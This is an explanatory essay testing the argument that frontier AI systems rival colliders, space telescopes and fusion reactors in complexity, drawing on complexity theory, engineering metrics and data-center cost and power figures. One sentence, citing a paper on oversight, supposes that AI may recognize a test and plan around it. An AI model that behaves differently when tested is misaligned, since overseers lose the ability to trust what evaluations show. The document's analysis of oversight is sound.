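# The complexity of frontier AI systems compared with large scientific instruments, and what it means for oversight

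## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A frontier AI system is a leading AI model together with the data centers, software and staff that train and run it. Since about 2023, executives, scientists and commentators have compared these systems with the largest scientific machines, such as particle colliders, space telescopes and fusion reactors. Most of the comparisons are about money, but people also use them in an argument about oversight. The argument is that frontier AI systems have become so large and intricate that outsiders can check only parts of them, and that even the companies behind them don't fully understand what they run. People usually make only parts of this argument at a time.

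### The parts of a frontier AI system

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) that does the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. (It is unrelated to the particle accelerators used in physics.) Much of this arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor performs the individual operations one after another. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *AI's Scale* (2026) that this can be too slow to train a big network at all. Graphics chips perform many of the operations at once. In 2012, two of them in a student's bedroom were enough to run AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set AI on its present course. MacKenzie cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the computation behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.

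Technicians mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks, which are tall metal cabinets. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes servers, cables and cooling equipment in a building where almost nothing happens, by design, because unusual activity usually means that something has gone wrong.

A network joins the racks into a cluster, a set of accelerators that can work on one job. During training, each accelerator does a share of the computation and keeps exchanging intermediate results with the others, so a single bad link can hold up the rest. Jack Clark (2024) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 383* that someone building a computer at home occasionally gets a faulty memory chip or some odd wiring, but anyone who links hundreds or thousands of computers is certain to run into strange problems. The startup together.ai therefore tests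 each cluster before accepting it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, recalled in the podcast interview *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026) that some cables had simply been too tight, which degraded the signal and stopped the computer from working.

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a cluster needs a power supply and a cooling system to match. One agreement between OpenAI and the chipmaker AMD covers roughly six gigawatts of computing, about three times what the Hoover Dam can generate, according to Fortune (2025). Power and cooling now limit how much computing hardware a company can put in one place. Anton Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions.

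Software makes all this hardware behave as one machine. During a training run, which sets a model's behavior from data, it divides the work among the accelerators and saves copies, called checkpoints, from which the run can restart after a failure. Meta (2024) reported that its engineers used to train many models, such as those that rank posts in a feed, on relatively few chips each. Generative AI brought fewer but enormous jobs, and the company had to rethink its software, hardware and network for them. Separate serving software runs the finished model to answer users' requests.

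A training run produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Software sets the weights, not a programmer. For a language model, the software repeatedly has the network predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights. According to SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026), 200 billion weights printed in 14-point type would cover about 46 square miles of paper, roughly the area of San Francisco.

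Frontier AI systems also depend on researchers, engineers, people who assemble the training data, and technicians who remove failed parts by hand. These people don't all work for the same employer. For its Stargate data-center program, OpenAI lists partners in cloud infrastructure, chips, energy, construction, finance and operations.

### The instruments on the other side of the comparison

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring-shaped machine in a tunnel under the French-Swiss border, where the physics laboratory CERN smashes particles together to study what matter is made of. The James Webb Space Telescope is an infrared observatory far beyond the moon, which NASA and the European and Canadian space agencies operate to look at distant galaxies, stars and planets. ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France. The governments building it hope to show that fusing hydrogen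 nuclei can release more energy than it takes to heat them.

### How the comparison arose

An early and much-repeated remark about the complexity of AI comes from an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March 2023. Six days after the company released GPT-4, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that someone had said to him that morning that the model was "the most complex software object humanity has yet produced". Altman thought this might be right, but immediately added that it would be trivial in a couple of decades. The remark did not mention large scientific instruments.

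In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman is referring to the complexity that "goes into producing this one set of numbers". A little earlier, he had described how OpenAI collects and cleans data, runs the training and chooses the network's design, and said that the improvement over the previous model came from hundreds of complicated things whose effects multiply. So the remark is about the work of making the weights, and it compares GPT-4 with other software. New Atlas' *Sam Altman asks*, an article about the interview, quoted the passage in full, then repeated it as a display quotation attributed to Altman that left out the anonymous acquaintance and the "might".

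The comparison with large scientific instruments comes from proposals for public funding. Around the time of the 2024 American elections, Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, observed that no university owned enough GPUs to train the most powerful models. In *The Need for New “AI Telescopes”*, he called the stakes too fundamental to leave to companies alone and cited the Large Hadron Collider and the Webb telescope, at around $10 billion each, as precedents. He argued that if societies could pay for those, they could pay for an "AI telescope", the largest data and computing center on Earth, which academic laboratories would share. In a longer version of the essay, he put the likely cost above $100 billion, at least ten times that of the largest earlier projects, and acknowledged that one or two decades of operation could bring it to $1 trillion.

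Others have made the same comparison under the name "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases it on cost, since countries pooled money for expensive, specialized physics equipment and could do so again for computing. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage sketched a version that a growing coalition of companies and countries would run. These proposals use the instruments as examples of what governments can finance together. Their reasoning doesn't depend on how complex a collider is, and whether such a laboratory would be easier to oversee is a separate question.

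The most direct comparison of costs came in January 2025, after Microsoft announced that it would invest about $80 billion that year in data centers for AI. In *Import AI 396*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared this with the $10 billion cost of Webb and noted that it would pay for eight such telescopes in a year. It also exceeded the $40 billion to $70 billion that ITER was expected to cost over 20 to 30 years. The political lesson Clark drew was that private firms were building a technology of geostrategic importance, with investments far larger than what governments routinely spend on research. He made no claim about complexity. The $80 billion also covered data centers around the world, which run cloud applications as well as train models, rather than a single machine.

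Spending has grown so much since then that writers now compare it with larger projects. In a blog post on a 2026 summit in Berkeley, the company Lightsource cited forecasts of nearly $800 billion in capital spending by the biggest data-center builders that year. It calculated that, at that rate, they spend as much as the whole Apollo program cost, about $309 billion in today's money, roughly every five months.

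### The argument in five steps

Joined together, with the gaps filled in, these remarks yield an argument that leads from money to oversight:

1. Spending on AI exceeds spending on the largest scientific instruments.
2. Spending on that scale buys complexity, meaning many different parts that depend strongly on one another.
3. Frontier AI systems are therefore as complex as those instruments.
4. Therefore nobody understands a whole frontier AI system.
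5. Therefore audits, in which outsiders examine whether claims about a system or its developer are true, remain partial; failures are hard to foresee; and few organizations can build or check such a system.

Clark and Lightsource make the spending claim outright, and the arithmetic supports it if one accepts comparing a year of investment in many sites with the full cost of one instrument.

The claim that spending more on a system makes it more complex is an inference, though engineers say something close to it. Clark warned of strange problems that arise when people connect thousands of computers in clusters, and Meta (2025) wrote that AI requires innovation at every layer, from hardware and software to networks and data centers. But these observations are about size and novelty. They don't establish cost as a measure of how intricate the result is, and Clark's comparison with Webb and ITER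 was about cost.

The claim that AI systems are as complex as the instruments is also an inference, and some physicists would dispute it. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) calls the field's data volume and the complexity of its data flows "unparalleled". It cites the large experiments at the Hadron Collider, which move more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) a year among dozens of computing centers. The document was written to make a case for investment in particle physics, so it probably exaggerates somewhat. But the people making this explicit claim about complexity work with one of the machines, and Altman's secondhand remark about software doesn't refute it.

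Many people assert part of the claim that nobody understands a whole system, the part about the model's weights. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI did not always know why its model does one thing and not another. The New Atlas article went further, saying that nobody truly understands how GPT works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes trained models as "unthinkably complex and inscrutable". None of these sources extends the claim to the rest of the system, the buildings, networks and software taken together.

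Their reasons also differ from the argument's. They consider models opaque because an automatic process, rather than a designer, sets the weights. That would be equally true of a model that cost very little to train. If they are right, the claim that we don't know what goes on inside a model doesn't depend on budgets or comparisons with colliders, and it would hold even if data centers were quite simple.

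Other papers also reach the conclusions about oversight through different arguments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one that rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The obstacle it addresses is secrecy, which a company can remove by opening its records. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) holds that oversight methods from other fields suit frontier AI badly because AI moves faster, crosses borders, can do irreversible harm, and may be able to recognize a test and plan around it. It also notes that the largest laboratories can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight. On who can build the systems, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that training runs and clusters have become too expensive for academic and open-source groups, and that this expense has driven every frontier AI company into partnership with a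 big technology firm.

Altman's interview contains evidence both for and against the claim that failures are hard to foresee. He said that the public finds abilities and weaknesses in each new model that OpenAI could never have found internally. He also marveled at how well the company could predict a model's general level of ability before fully training it. Both can be true if overall performance is predictable but particular faults are not, and an overseer would mostly care about the faults.

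No published work appears to state all five steps as one chain. The nearest is *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024), which attributes two of the same problems to the pursuit of scale. It argues that demand for data encourages data practices that nobody can audit, and that expensive, scarce hardware and talent concentrate power over AI in a few hands. An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East makes a shorter argument, from the size of computing clusters to concentrated control, and warns that accountability rarely follows when power centralizes on this scale. Both arguments are based on scale, and neither relies on complexity.

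This distinction matters for oversight because public money and compulsory disclosure would do much to solve problems of cost and secrecy, but might not solve the problem of complexity. An auditor with a generous budget and every file the company holds could still be unable to tell how a complex system will behave.

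## Does a large budget show that a machine is complex?

The second step of the argument is that spending on the scale seen in AI produces complex machines. Whether this is true depends on what "complex" means, because engineers and scientists use the word for at least four properties of a machine. A bigger budget doesn't necessarily increase all of them.

### Four meanings of complexity

The most obvious meaning of complexity is the number of parts, but that number depends on how finely the machine is divided. Sinha and de Weck (2013) divided a geared jet engine into 73 components in *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems*. In the lecture *When is complex too complex?*, de Weck (2016) quoted a news report that put the number of parts in Pratt & Whitney's engine of that type at about 800.

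Variety is the number of different kinds of part. A brick wall has thousands of parts but very little variety. Dependence is how strongly the parts affect one another. A wall can stay up after losing a brick, but a watch stops if it loses a gear. *Structural Complexity* (Sinha, Omer and de Weck, 2013) treats the complexity of a machine's structure as a combination of number, variety and dependence.

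People also judge a system's complexity by the length of its shortest full description. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave the example of a square of 64 letters. Copying it out takes 64 symbols, but the square consists of a few small blocks that recur, and Simon described it in 35 symbols by naming each block. A square without any repetition would have no description shorter than itself.

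### Near-decomposability

Simon roughly defined a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. Someone who knows the parts and the laws they follow still can't easily work out what the whole will do. He argued that people can understand many such systems anyway, because the systems are nearly decomposable. The parts fall into groups, or modules, and interact much more within a module than between modules.

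To show what follows from this, he imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. In general, each module behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only through totals or averages.

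An inspector can check a nearly decomposable machine one module at a time. Simon thought that systems without this structure might largely escape our understanding, because to analyze them we would have to keep track of all their elementary parts at once. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, calls his view significantly incomplete compared with newer theories of complex adaptive systems. But the commentary is about societies, and Simon's account fits machines better.

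Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches are equally complex and have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles his piece by piece, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time he adds a part. Anyone who judged complexity by the cost of labor would wrongly conclude that Tempus's watches were far more complex.

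### A formula, and the cost of complexity

Sinha and de Weck proposed a way to put a number on structural complexity:

C = C₁ + C₂ × C₃

C₁ is the total complexity of the individual parts. Engineers score each part from 0 to 5, with higher scores for less proven technology. C₂ is the total complexity of the connections between pairs of parts. A connection that carries control signals as well as mechanical load scores higher than one that carries only load.

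C₃ depends on the pattern of the connections. To calculate it, an engineer draws up a table with a row and a column for every part, and enters 1 where two parts connect and 0 where they don't. Any such table is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and the weights are known in linear algebra as its singular values. C₃ is the total of these weights divided by the number of parts. Suppose a machine has seven parts and six connections. If all the connections run to one central part, the weights add up to 4.9. If the parts form a branching tree instead, they add up to 6.83.

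Sinha and de Weck scored a small fluid system with a controller, pump, valve, filter and motor. The parts had a total score of 12, as did the connections, and the pattern term was 1.12, so the structural complexity was 12 + 12 × 1.12, or 25.44. They then compared an older jet engine with the newer geared one. The geared engine had only 6 percent more parts, but it had 361 connections instead of 269, and its structural complexity was 40 percent higher.

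They also proposed that the cost of developing a machine rises faster than its complexity, in proportion to complexity raised to a power greater than 1. Their industrial evidence is thin. A family of hair dryers gave an exponent of 1.16 and a group of satellites gave 1.3, but each figure came from three data points, and they warned that the results were not statistically significant.

They therefore also ran experiments, timing volunteers as they built molecules from pictures with a ball-and-stick chemistry kit. The times included correcting mistakes. With eight volunteers, the exponent relating building time to complexity was 1.51. Sinha and colleagues reported 1.69 with 12 volunteers, and de Weck gave 1.48 in a lecture for a version with 17 volunteers and 12 molecules. The spread of the building times also grew faster than complexity, so it became harder to predict how long a build would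 take (Sinha and de Weck, 2016, *Empirical Validation of Structural Complexity Metric and Complexity Management for Engineering Systems*). As a rule of thumb, de Weck uses an exponent of 1.5, which means that 42 percent more complexity raises research and development costs by 69 percent.

These exponents agree fairly well with one another, but assembling a plastic molecule is very different from designing a satellite. Even if the rule holds for large machines, it shows that complexity raises cost. The argument about AI depends on the converse, that expensive machines are complex, which doesn't follow because other things also raise costs, as bad organization did for Tempus.

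A small budget doesn't guarantee a simple machine either. In 1971 Congress capped spending on Space Shuttle development at $5.15 billion. In de Weck's account, the result was a complex and fragile vehicle that needed a workforce of 20,000 and cost $192 billion over its lifetime of 135 launches. He blames the cap and a failure to plan how much complexity the program could handle.

### Complexity as knowledge

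Some economists measure complexity by what people have to know to make something. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) calls the amount of knowledge that one person can hold a personbyte. A product that takes 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people with different expertise, in one organization or several. On this view, a product is complex if making it takes more knowledge than one person can hold.

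A frontier AI system clearly passes this test, but so do most modern products. Hausmann and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to make a computer from scratch, and they use the shirt business to show how many kinds of expertise a product can need. So the test can't show that an AI cluster is closer in complexity to the Hadron Collider than to a laptop.

A ranking would be more useful, and Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) had already devised one in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*. They compared a country to a child's bucket of Lego pieces and a product to a Lego model. We can't see into the buckets, but we can infer something about the pieces from the models each child builds. They applied this idea to export data. A country probably has many capabilities if it exports many products, including some that few other countries export. A product is probably complex if few countries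 export it and those countries also export many other things. The method repeatedly recalculates each country's score from the scores of its products, and each product's score from the scores of the countries that export it.

Hidalgo and Hausmann designed the measure to rank national economies and predict their growth. In the 2024 rankings that Chacua and Hartog (2026) give in *Complexity*, Japan ranks first among countries, and photographic plates and film rank first among products, followed by machinery for making semiconductors and electronics. Cocoa beans rank last, and crude oil is only three places above them, although countries earn large sums from it.

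Economists still disagree about what the index means. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) acknowledges that the index could be criticized as ad hoc because it lacked a theoretical foundation, and tries to provide one. Hidalgo (2022), in *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity*, compares such an index to a medical risk score, which combines many factors into a useful prediction but doesn't itself cause anything. Other researchers have extended the method to open-source software, but Chacua and Hartog caution that it may need adjusting outside trade. The method doesn't provide a way to compare individual facilities, such as a telescope and a data center.

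However, the idea behind it weakens the link between spending and complexity. A shirtmaker who imports cloth benefits from other people's knowledge of looms without having to learn it. A company that buys AI chips likewise benefits from the chipmaker's knowledge, and it can buy ten times as many without knowing ten times as much.

### What eight times the budget buys

If cost rises as complexity to the power 1.5, as in the rule of thumb, a machine that costs eight times as much as another is four times as complex, because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. Eight is the ratio in Clark's comparison of Microsoft's yearly spending with the cost of the Webb telescope. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI systems. With the hair dryers' exponent of 1.16, eight times the budget would mean about six times the complexity, and with 1.69, the highest exponent from the molecule experiments, it would mean about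 3.4 times.

Even this rule works only between machines of the same family, because a given amount of complexity costs more in some kinds of machine than in others. Sinha and colleagues found that it cost more in satellites than in the other products they studied. The rule is also about the one-time cost of developing a design. Clark wasn't comparing the costs of two designs, so putting his ratio into the formula tells us very little.

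Now suppose the larger budget pays for eight identical telescopes. There are eight times as many parts, but no new kinds of part, and no telescope depends on another. The full description needs only a few more words, telling the factory to build eight. By most of the meanings above, the extra money adds almost no complexity. The formula, however, adds up all the parts whether or not they are alike, so it gives eight separate copies eight times the complexity of one. That makes it a poor guide to a machine that consists largely of copies.

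### Copies that act in step

An AI cluster repeats one accelerator design many thousands of times, in servers and racks that are also copies of one another. Simon discussed natural objects with this kind of repeated structure. A diamond is a huge number of carbon atoms in the same arrangement. A bigger diamond costs more, but describing it takes hardly any more words.

A single accelerator is still complex. Sinha and de Weck warn that people badly underestimate a system's complexity when they treat its subsystems as plain components. But the first accelerator already contains all of that complexity, and the ten-thousandth adds no new design.

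The software can look simple too. In *microgpt*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy presents 200 lines of Python that train and run a small GPT-type language model without outside libraries. He writes that the program contains the complete algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a commentary on the program, marvels that the core technology of the AI boom fits into so little code, but concedes that this may be an oversimplification.

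Karpathy's short program is good evidence that the basic method is simple, but weak evidence that the machine carrying it out at full size is simple too. Simon's essay distinguishes between a blueprint, which describes a finished object, and a recipe, which describes how to make it. Karpathy's program is a recipe. Producing a particular model also requires the training data, which for a frontier model is an enormous body of text, and nobody can tell from the program alone how the finished model will behave. The "efficiency" that Karpathy sets aside also includes the networks, the checkpoints and the software that divides up the work, which take up much of the engineering in a frontier system.

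The hardware part of the objection is harder to answer. The usual reply is that copies that must act in step interact in ways a single unit never would. Electricity use provides some of the clearest evidence. *EasyRider* (2026) describes how the accelerators in a training job compute, pause to exchange results, then compute again, nearly in unison. During a pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, falls by 80 percent within milliseconds. The swings from one chip are too small to matter to a power company, but *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that they add up across the whole site when most of a cluster is working on a single job. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second.

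Some of these effects have puzzled engineers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews measurements by the utility Dominion, which recorded a swing in demand that repeated about every two and a half seconds. At first, people mistook it for a sign that the grid was unstable. In another case, a much faster oscillation came from an area with many data centers and lasted about two hours. The owner of one facility eventually confirmed that its backup power units had caused it.

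The reply shows that a cluster is more than a collection of accelerators. During a training run, a cluster is not "nearly decomposable" in Simon's sense, even over very short periods, because each accelerator has to wait for results from the others. This fits Clark's warning about strange problems in clusters, and some failures appear only at scale.

But the reply doesn't show that complexity grows with the number of copies. Machines that all do the same thing at the same time are fairly easy to describe. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) represents the power demand of training as a signal that fluctuates around one main frequency. The engineers of the 100-megawatt cluster eliminated the swings with software that runs dummy calculations on the accelerators during the pauses. The backup power units are better evidence of complexity. Repetition alone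 would not have caused the trouble there, which came from variety and dependence together, as a different kind of equipment interacted with the grid. Someone had to take measurements to find the cause.

The reply is also weaker for serving than for training, because different users' requests can mostly run separately. The 2025 study of grid oscillations treats serving as intermittent and small in scale, although its model lacked measurements from the newest data centers. An operator could run one huge training job on a cluster in the morning and thousands of unrelated requests in the afternoon. The accelerators would depend on one another far more in the morning, even though the cluster cost the same.

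## How do AI data centers compare with colliders, telescopes and fusion reactors?

Budget is a poor guide to complexity, so a fair test has to compare the machines themselves. Two sites can represent frontier AI. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and Anthropic uses part of it. Microsoft's Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, probably trains models for OpenAI.

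The owners publish only some of the figures, and Epoch AI estimates the rest from satellite images, permits, company filings and the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the Colossus 2 site's IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing hardware without cooling, at 946 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the real figure is probably between 680 and 1,320 megawatts. In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data center by this measure. By November Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

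Several figures for the collider describe only ATLAS, its largest detector, which is 46 meters long and records collisions at one point on the ring. The cost range for ITER is the one Clark cited. ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished parts rather than cash, so any total is an estimate. Blank cells mean the figure is missing.

| | Hadron Collider and detectors | Webb telescope | ITER | Colossus 2 | Fairwater Wisconsin |
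|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 6.5–8 billion francs (about $8–10 billion) | about $10 billion | $40–70 billion | $35.8 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Power | about 120 MW | about 2 kW | 110 MW, with peaks of 620 MW | 946 MW, computing only | 369 MW, computing only |
| Main parts | 9,593 magnets | 18 mirror segments, 178 release devices | about 1 million components | at least 440,000 accelerators | about 175,000 accelerators (inferred) |
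| Cabling or data channels | 100 million channels, 3,000 km of cable (ATLAS) | | 100,000 km of superconducting strand | | 193 km of buried power cable |
| Software | 4 million lines of C++ (ATLAS) | | | | |
| Staff | over 5,500 members (ATLAS) | | | | hundreds on site |
| Time to build | 12 years | 17 years | about 24 years, as planned in 2024 | 8 months to the first cluster, under 16 to present size | just under 3 years |
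| In service | 2008 to June 2026, restart due in 2030 | since 2022 | planned from 2034 | since October 2025 | since April 2026 |

Fairwater's count of about 175,000 accelerators is inferred from its computing power, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates is equal to that of 446,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The calculation uses the ratio at Colossus 2, where at least 440,000 newer accelerators match about 1.1 million H100s.

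### Yearly budgets and single machines

Clark's ratio of eight is one year of Microsoft's investment across many sites divided by the full price of a single telescope that took 17 years to build. The industry's capacity is also spread across many sites. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and Colossus 2 had about 6 percent of that total.

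Comparing one site with one instrument gives smaller ratios. At its present size, Colossus 2 cost as much as 3.6 Webb telescopes, and Fairwater cost as much as 1.4. Colossus 2's cost is fairly typical of the very largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists New Carlisle at $39.3 billion and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion.

CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the cost of the collider's materials at 4.3 billion Swiss francs. An older CERN page gives 6.5 billion with staff included. All the detectors together cost about 1.5 billion, mostly in separate budgets, though some of that may already be in the 6.5 billion. The collider and its detectors therefore cost between 6.5 and 8 billion francs, or $8 billion to $10 billion at $1.25 to the franc, before adjusting for inflation. Colossus 2 cost around four times as much.

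Even this comparison covers only construction costs. CERN put the resources for running the collider from 2009 to 2012 at about 1.1 billion francs a year. That figure looks high, because it is close to the laboratory's whole annual budget, but even at half that rate, running costs would have exceeded the construction cost in about 12 years. Colossus 2 also has running costs, and its hardware ages faster. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) writes off AI chips over four years when calculating how much AI hardware the United States has. On that assumption, a site would need four or five sets of chips to match the collider's 18 years between first beam and shutdown.

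Published prices for the same AI site also differ. Microsoft announced Fairwater as a $3.3 billion project in 2024, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026), while Epoch AI estimates $14.0 billion. Hardware probably explains most of the gap. The difference is about $61,000 for each of 175,000 accelerators, a plausible price for a chip and its share of the servers and network. Epoch AI uses another definition in its separate database of clusters, where the price includes chips and networking but not the building.

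Adding up spending by different companies can also count the same accelerators twice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for the use of hardware that other companies own, and those companies' investments already include the cost of that hardware.

The AI industry as a whole is better measured as a share of the economy than against a telescope. Berg and Ho calculated that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year, and that NASA took 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The increase alone is nearly as large as NASA's peak share. Apollo looks much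 larger as a share of GDP than it does after adjusting only for prices. NASA's 0.8 percent would be about $244 billion of today's GDP for a single year, which isn't far below the $309 billion in price-adjusted dollars that Lightsource gave for the entire Apollo program.

### How fast the AI sites are growing

Any figure for an AI site soon goes out of date. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI reports that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints that growth has slowed further since then, but they aren't statistically significant. Total installed computing power is growing at much the same pace. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 2.6-fold over the previous year.

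The largest single sites are growing faster than that. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google data center held it with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Less than two years later, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much. The record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt.

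The collider has improved much more slowly. Its collision energy rose from 7 teraelectronvolts in 2010 to 13.6 in 2022, so it didn't quite double in 12 years. CERN switched the machine off in the summer of 2026 for an upgrade that will take until 2030 and should raise the collision rate to as much as ten times the original design. At the recent pace, the record for an AI site would double almost seven times in those four years, although power and money may well run short first.

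AI data centers grow mostly by repeating the same design. Microsoft is building several identical Fairwater sites, and Colossus 2 has expanded by adding blocks of about 110,000 processors each. The Large Hadron Collider's upgrade, by contrast, replaces 1.2 kilometers of magnets and other equipment with new designs and gives its two biggest detectors new tracking systems with billions of data channels.

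### Where the instruments still lead

The instruments contain far more parts that had to be invented for them. The collider's main magnets are 15 meters long and weigh tens of tonnes. They carry current without resistance only when liquid helium cools them to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, which is colder than outer space. CERN couldn't buy such magnets ready-made. CERN's *LHC Machine Outreach* lists about 6,200 more magnets that only correct the beam. The helium system alone needs some 40,000 leak-tight pipe joints, according to CERN's *The LHC in numbers*. Data centers also contain plumbing, and Fairwater has 72.6 miles of piping, but pumps and chillers are ordinary industrial products even when a site needs unusually many.

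The detectors add another kind of variety. ATLAS surrounds the collision point with several layers, each of which detects particles by a different physical effect. One measures energy in liquid argon at −183°C, while another uses half a million plastic tiles that give off light when a particle passes through. The signals from all the layers have to be matched to the same collision, even though bunches of protons cross every 25 billionths of a second.

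The instruments also require more precision than data centers, at least at the scale of the whole machine. CERN compares making two protons collide to firing two needles from 10 kilometers apart so that they meet halfway. The 18 segments of Webb's mirror act as one surface only if motors align them to within a small fraction of the width of a hair. Nothing in the layout of a data center has to be nearly as exact. Even in a training run, a late result from one AI chip usually delays the job rather than ruining it.

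A technician can replace a failed part in a data center, but no astronaut could have gone to repair the James Webb Space Telescope the way crews had repaired Hubble. Webb was too big to fit in any rocket unfolded, so engineers folded it for its launch in December 2021, and it unfolded over the next two weeks on its way to an orbit 1.5 million kilometers from Earth. It had to extend a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court and swing the sides of its mirror into place, and all 178 release devices had to work. NASA identified 344 single points of failure, items whose failure alone could end or cripple the mission.

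Because of this difference, Webb's engineers spent years testing for faults they would never be able to repair, whereas the owner of a data center can accept many small faults and plan to work around them. Inspectors should therefore expect different engineering problems at Webb and Fairwater, even though the two cost similar amounts.

### The machine that makes the chips

The most precise work behind a data center happens in the factories that make its accelerator chips. A chip is a stack of patterned layers on silicon. To make a layer, a lithography machine projects the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch it into the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer detail. The most advanced machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 nanometers in the previous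 generation.

To produce that light, the machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The pattern blurs if the mirrors are uneven by more than about the width of an atom.

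ASML counts more than 100,000 parts in one of these machines, along with 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts. Trumpf, the German company that supplies the laser, counts about 457,000 parts in the laser alone. Both counts may be accurate, since ASML treats a finished subassembly as one part and Trumpf counts the pieces inside it. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and costs roughly $200 million, or nearly twice that in its newest version. That is a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 costs, but as a feat of engineering the machine is probably more comparable to the collider than the data center is.

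Whether the lithography machine belongs in the comparison depends on how complexity is defined. If it means the knowledge needed to make something, as it does for Hausmann and Hidalgo, the machine must count, along with ASML's suppliers and the chip factories. But that definition would also add the instruments' suppliers. CERN says that several thousand people and companies took part in building the collider, whose detectors and computers also contain many chips. Both sides of the comparison would grow and soon overlap.

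The case for leaving out the lithography machine is much stronger if the question is how a working system behaves. The machine can leave a defect in an AI chip, but it doesn't act on the chip after it leaves the factory and plays no part in the training run. In Simon's terms, it belongs to the system's recipe, not its blueprint. The table therefore leaves it out, although anyone asking who could build a frontier AI system from scratch would have to include it.

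### Row by row

The cost comparison supports a weaker version of the argument's first step. One large AI site now costs more than the collider or Webb, but probably less than ITER. Sites may later cost more than ITER too, because Epoch AI projects a cost of $58.0 billion for Colossus 2 in early 2027 and $85.7 billion for Fairwater in 2028.

AI data centers use far more power than large scientific instruments. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to a site's IT power, and average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Based on those ranges, Colossus 2 would use about 6,000 to 10,000 gigawatt-hours a year, or 10 to 17 times the collider's usual 600. But power use is nearly useless as a guide to complexity, since the Webb telescope runs on about 2 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle draws.

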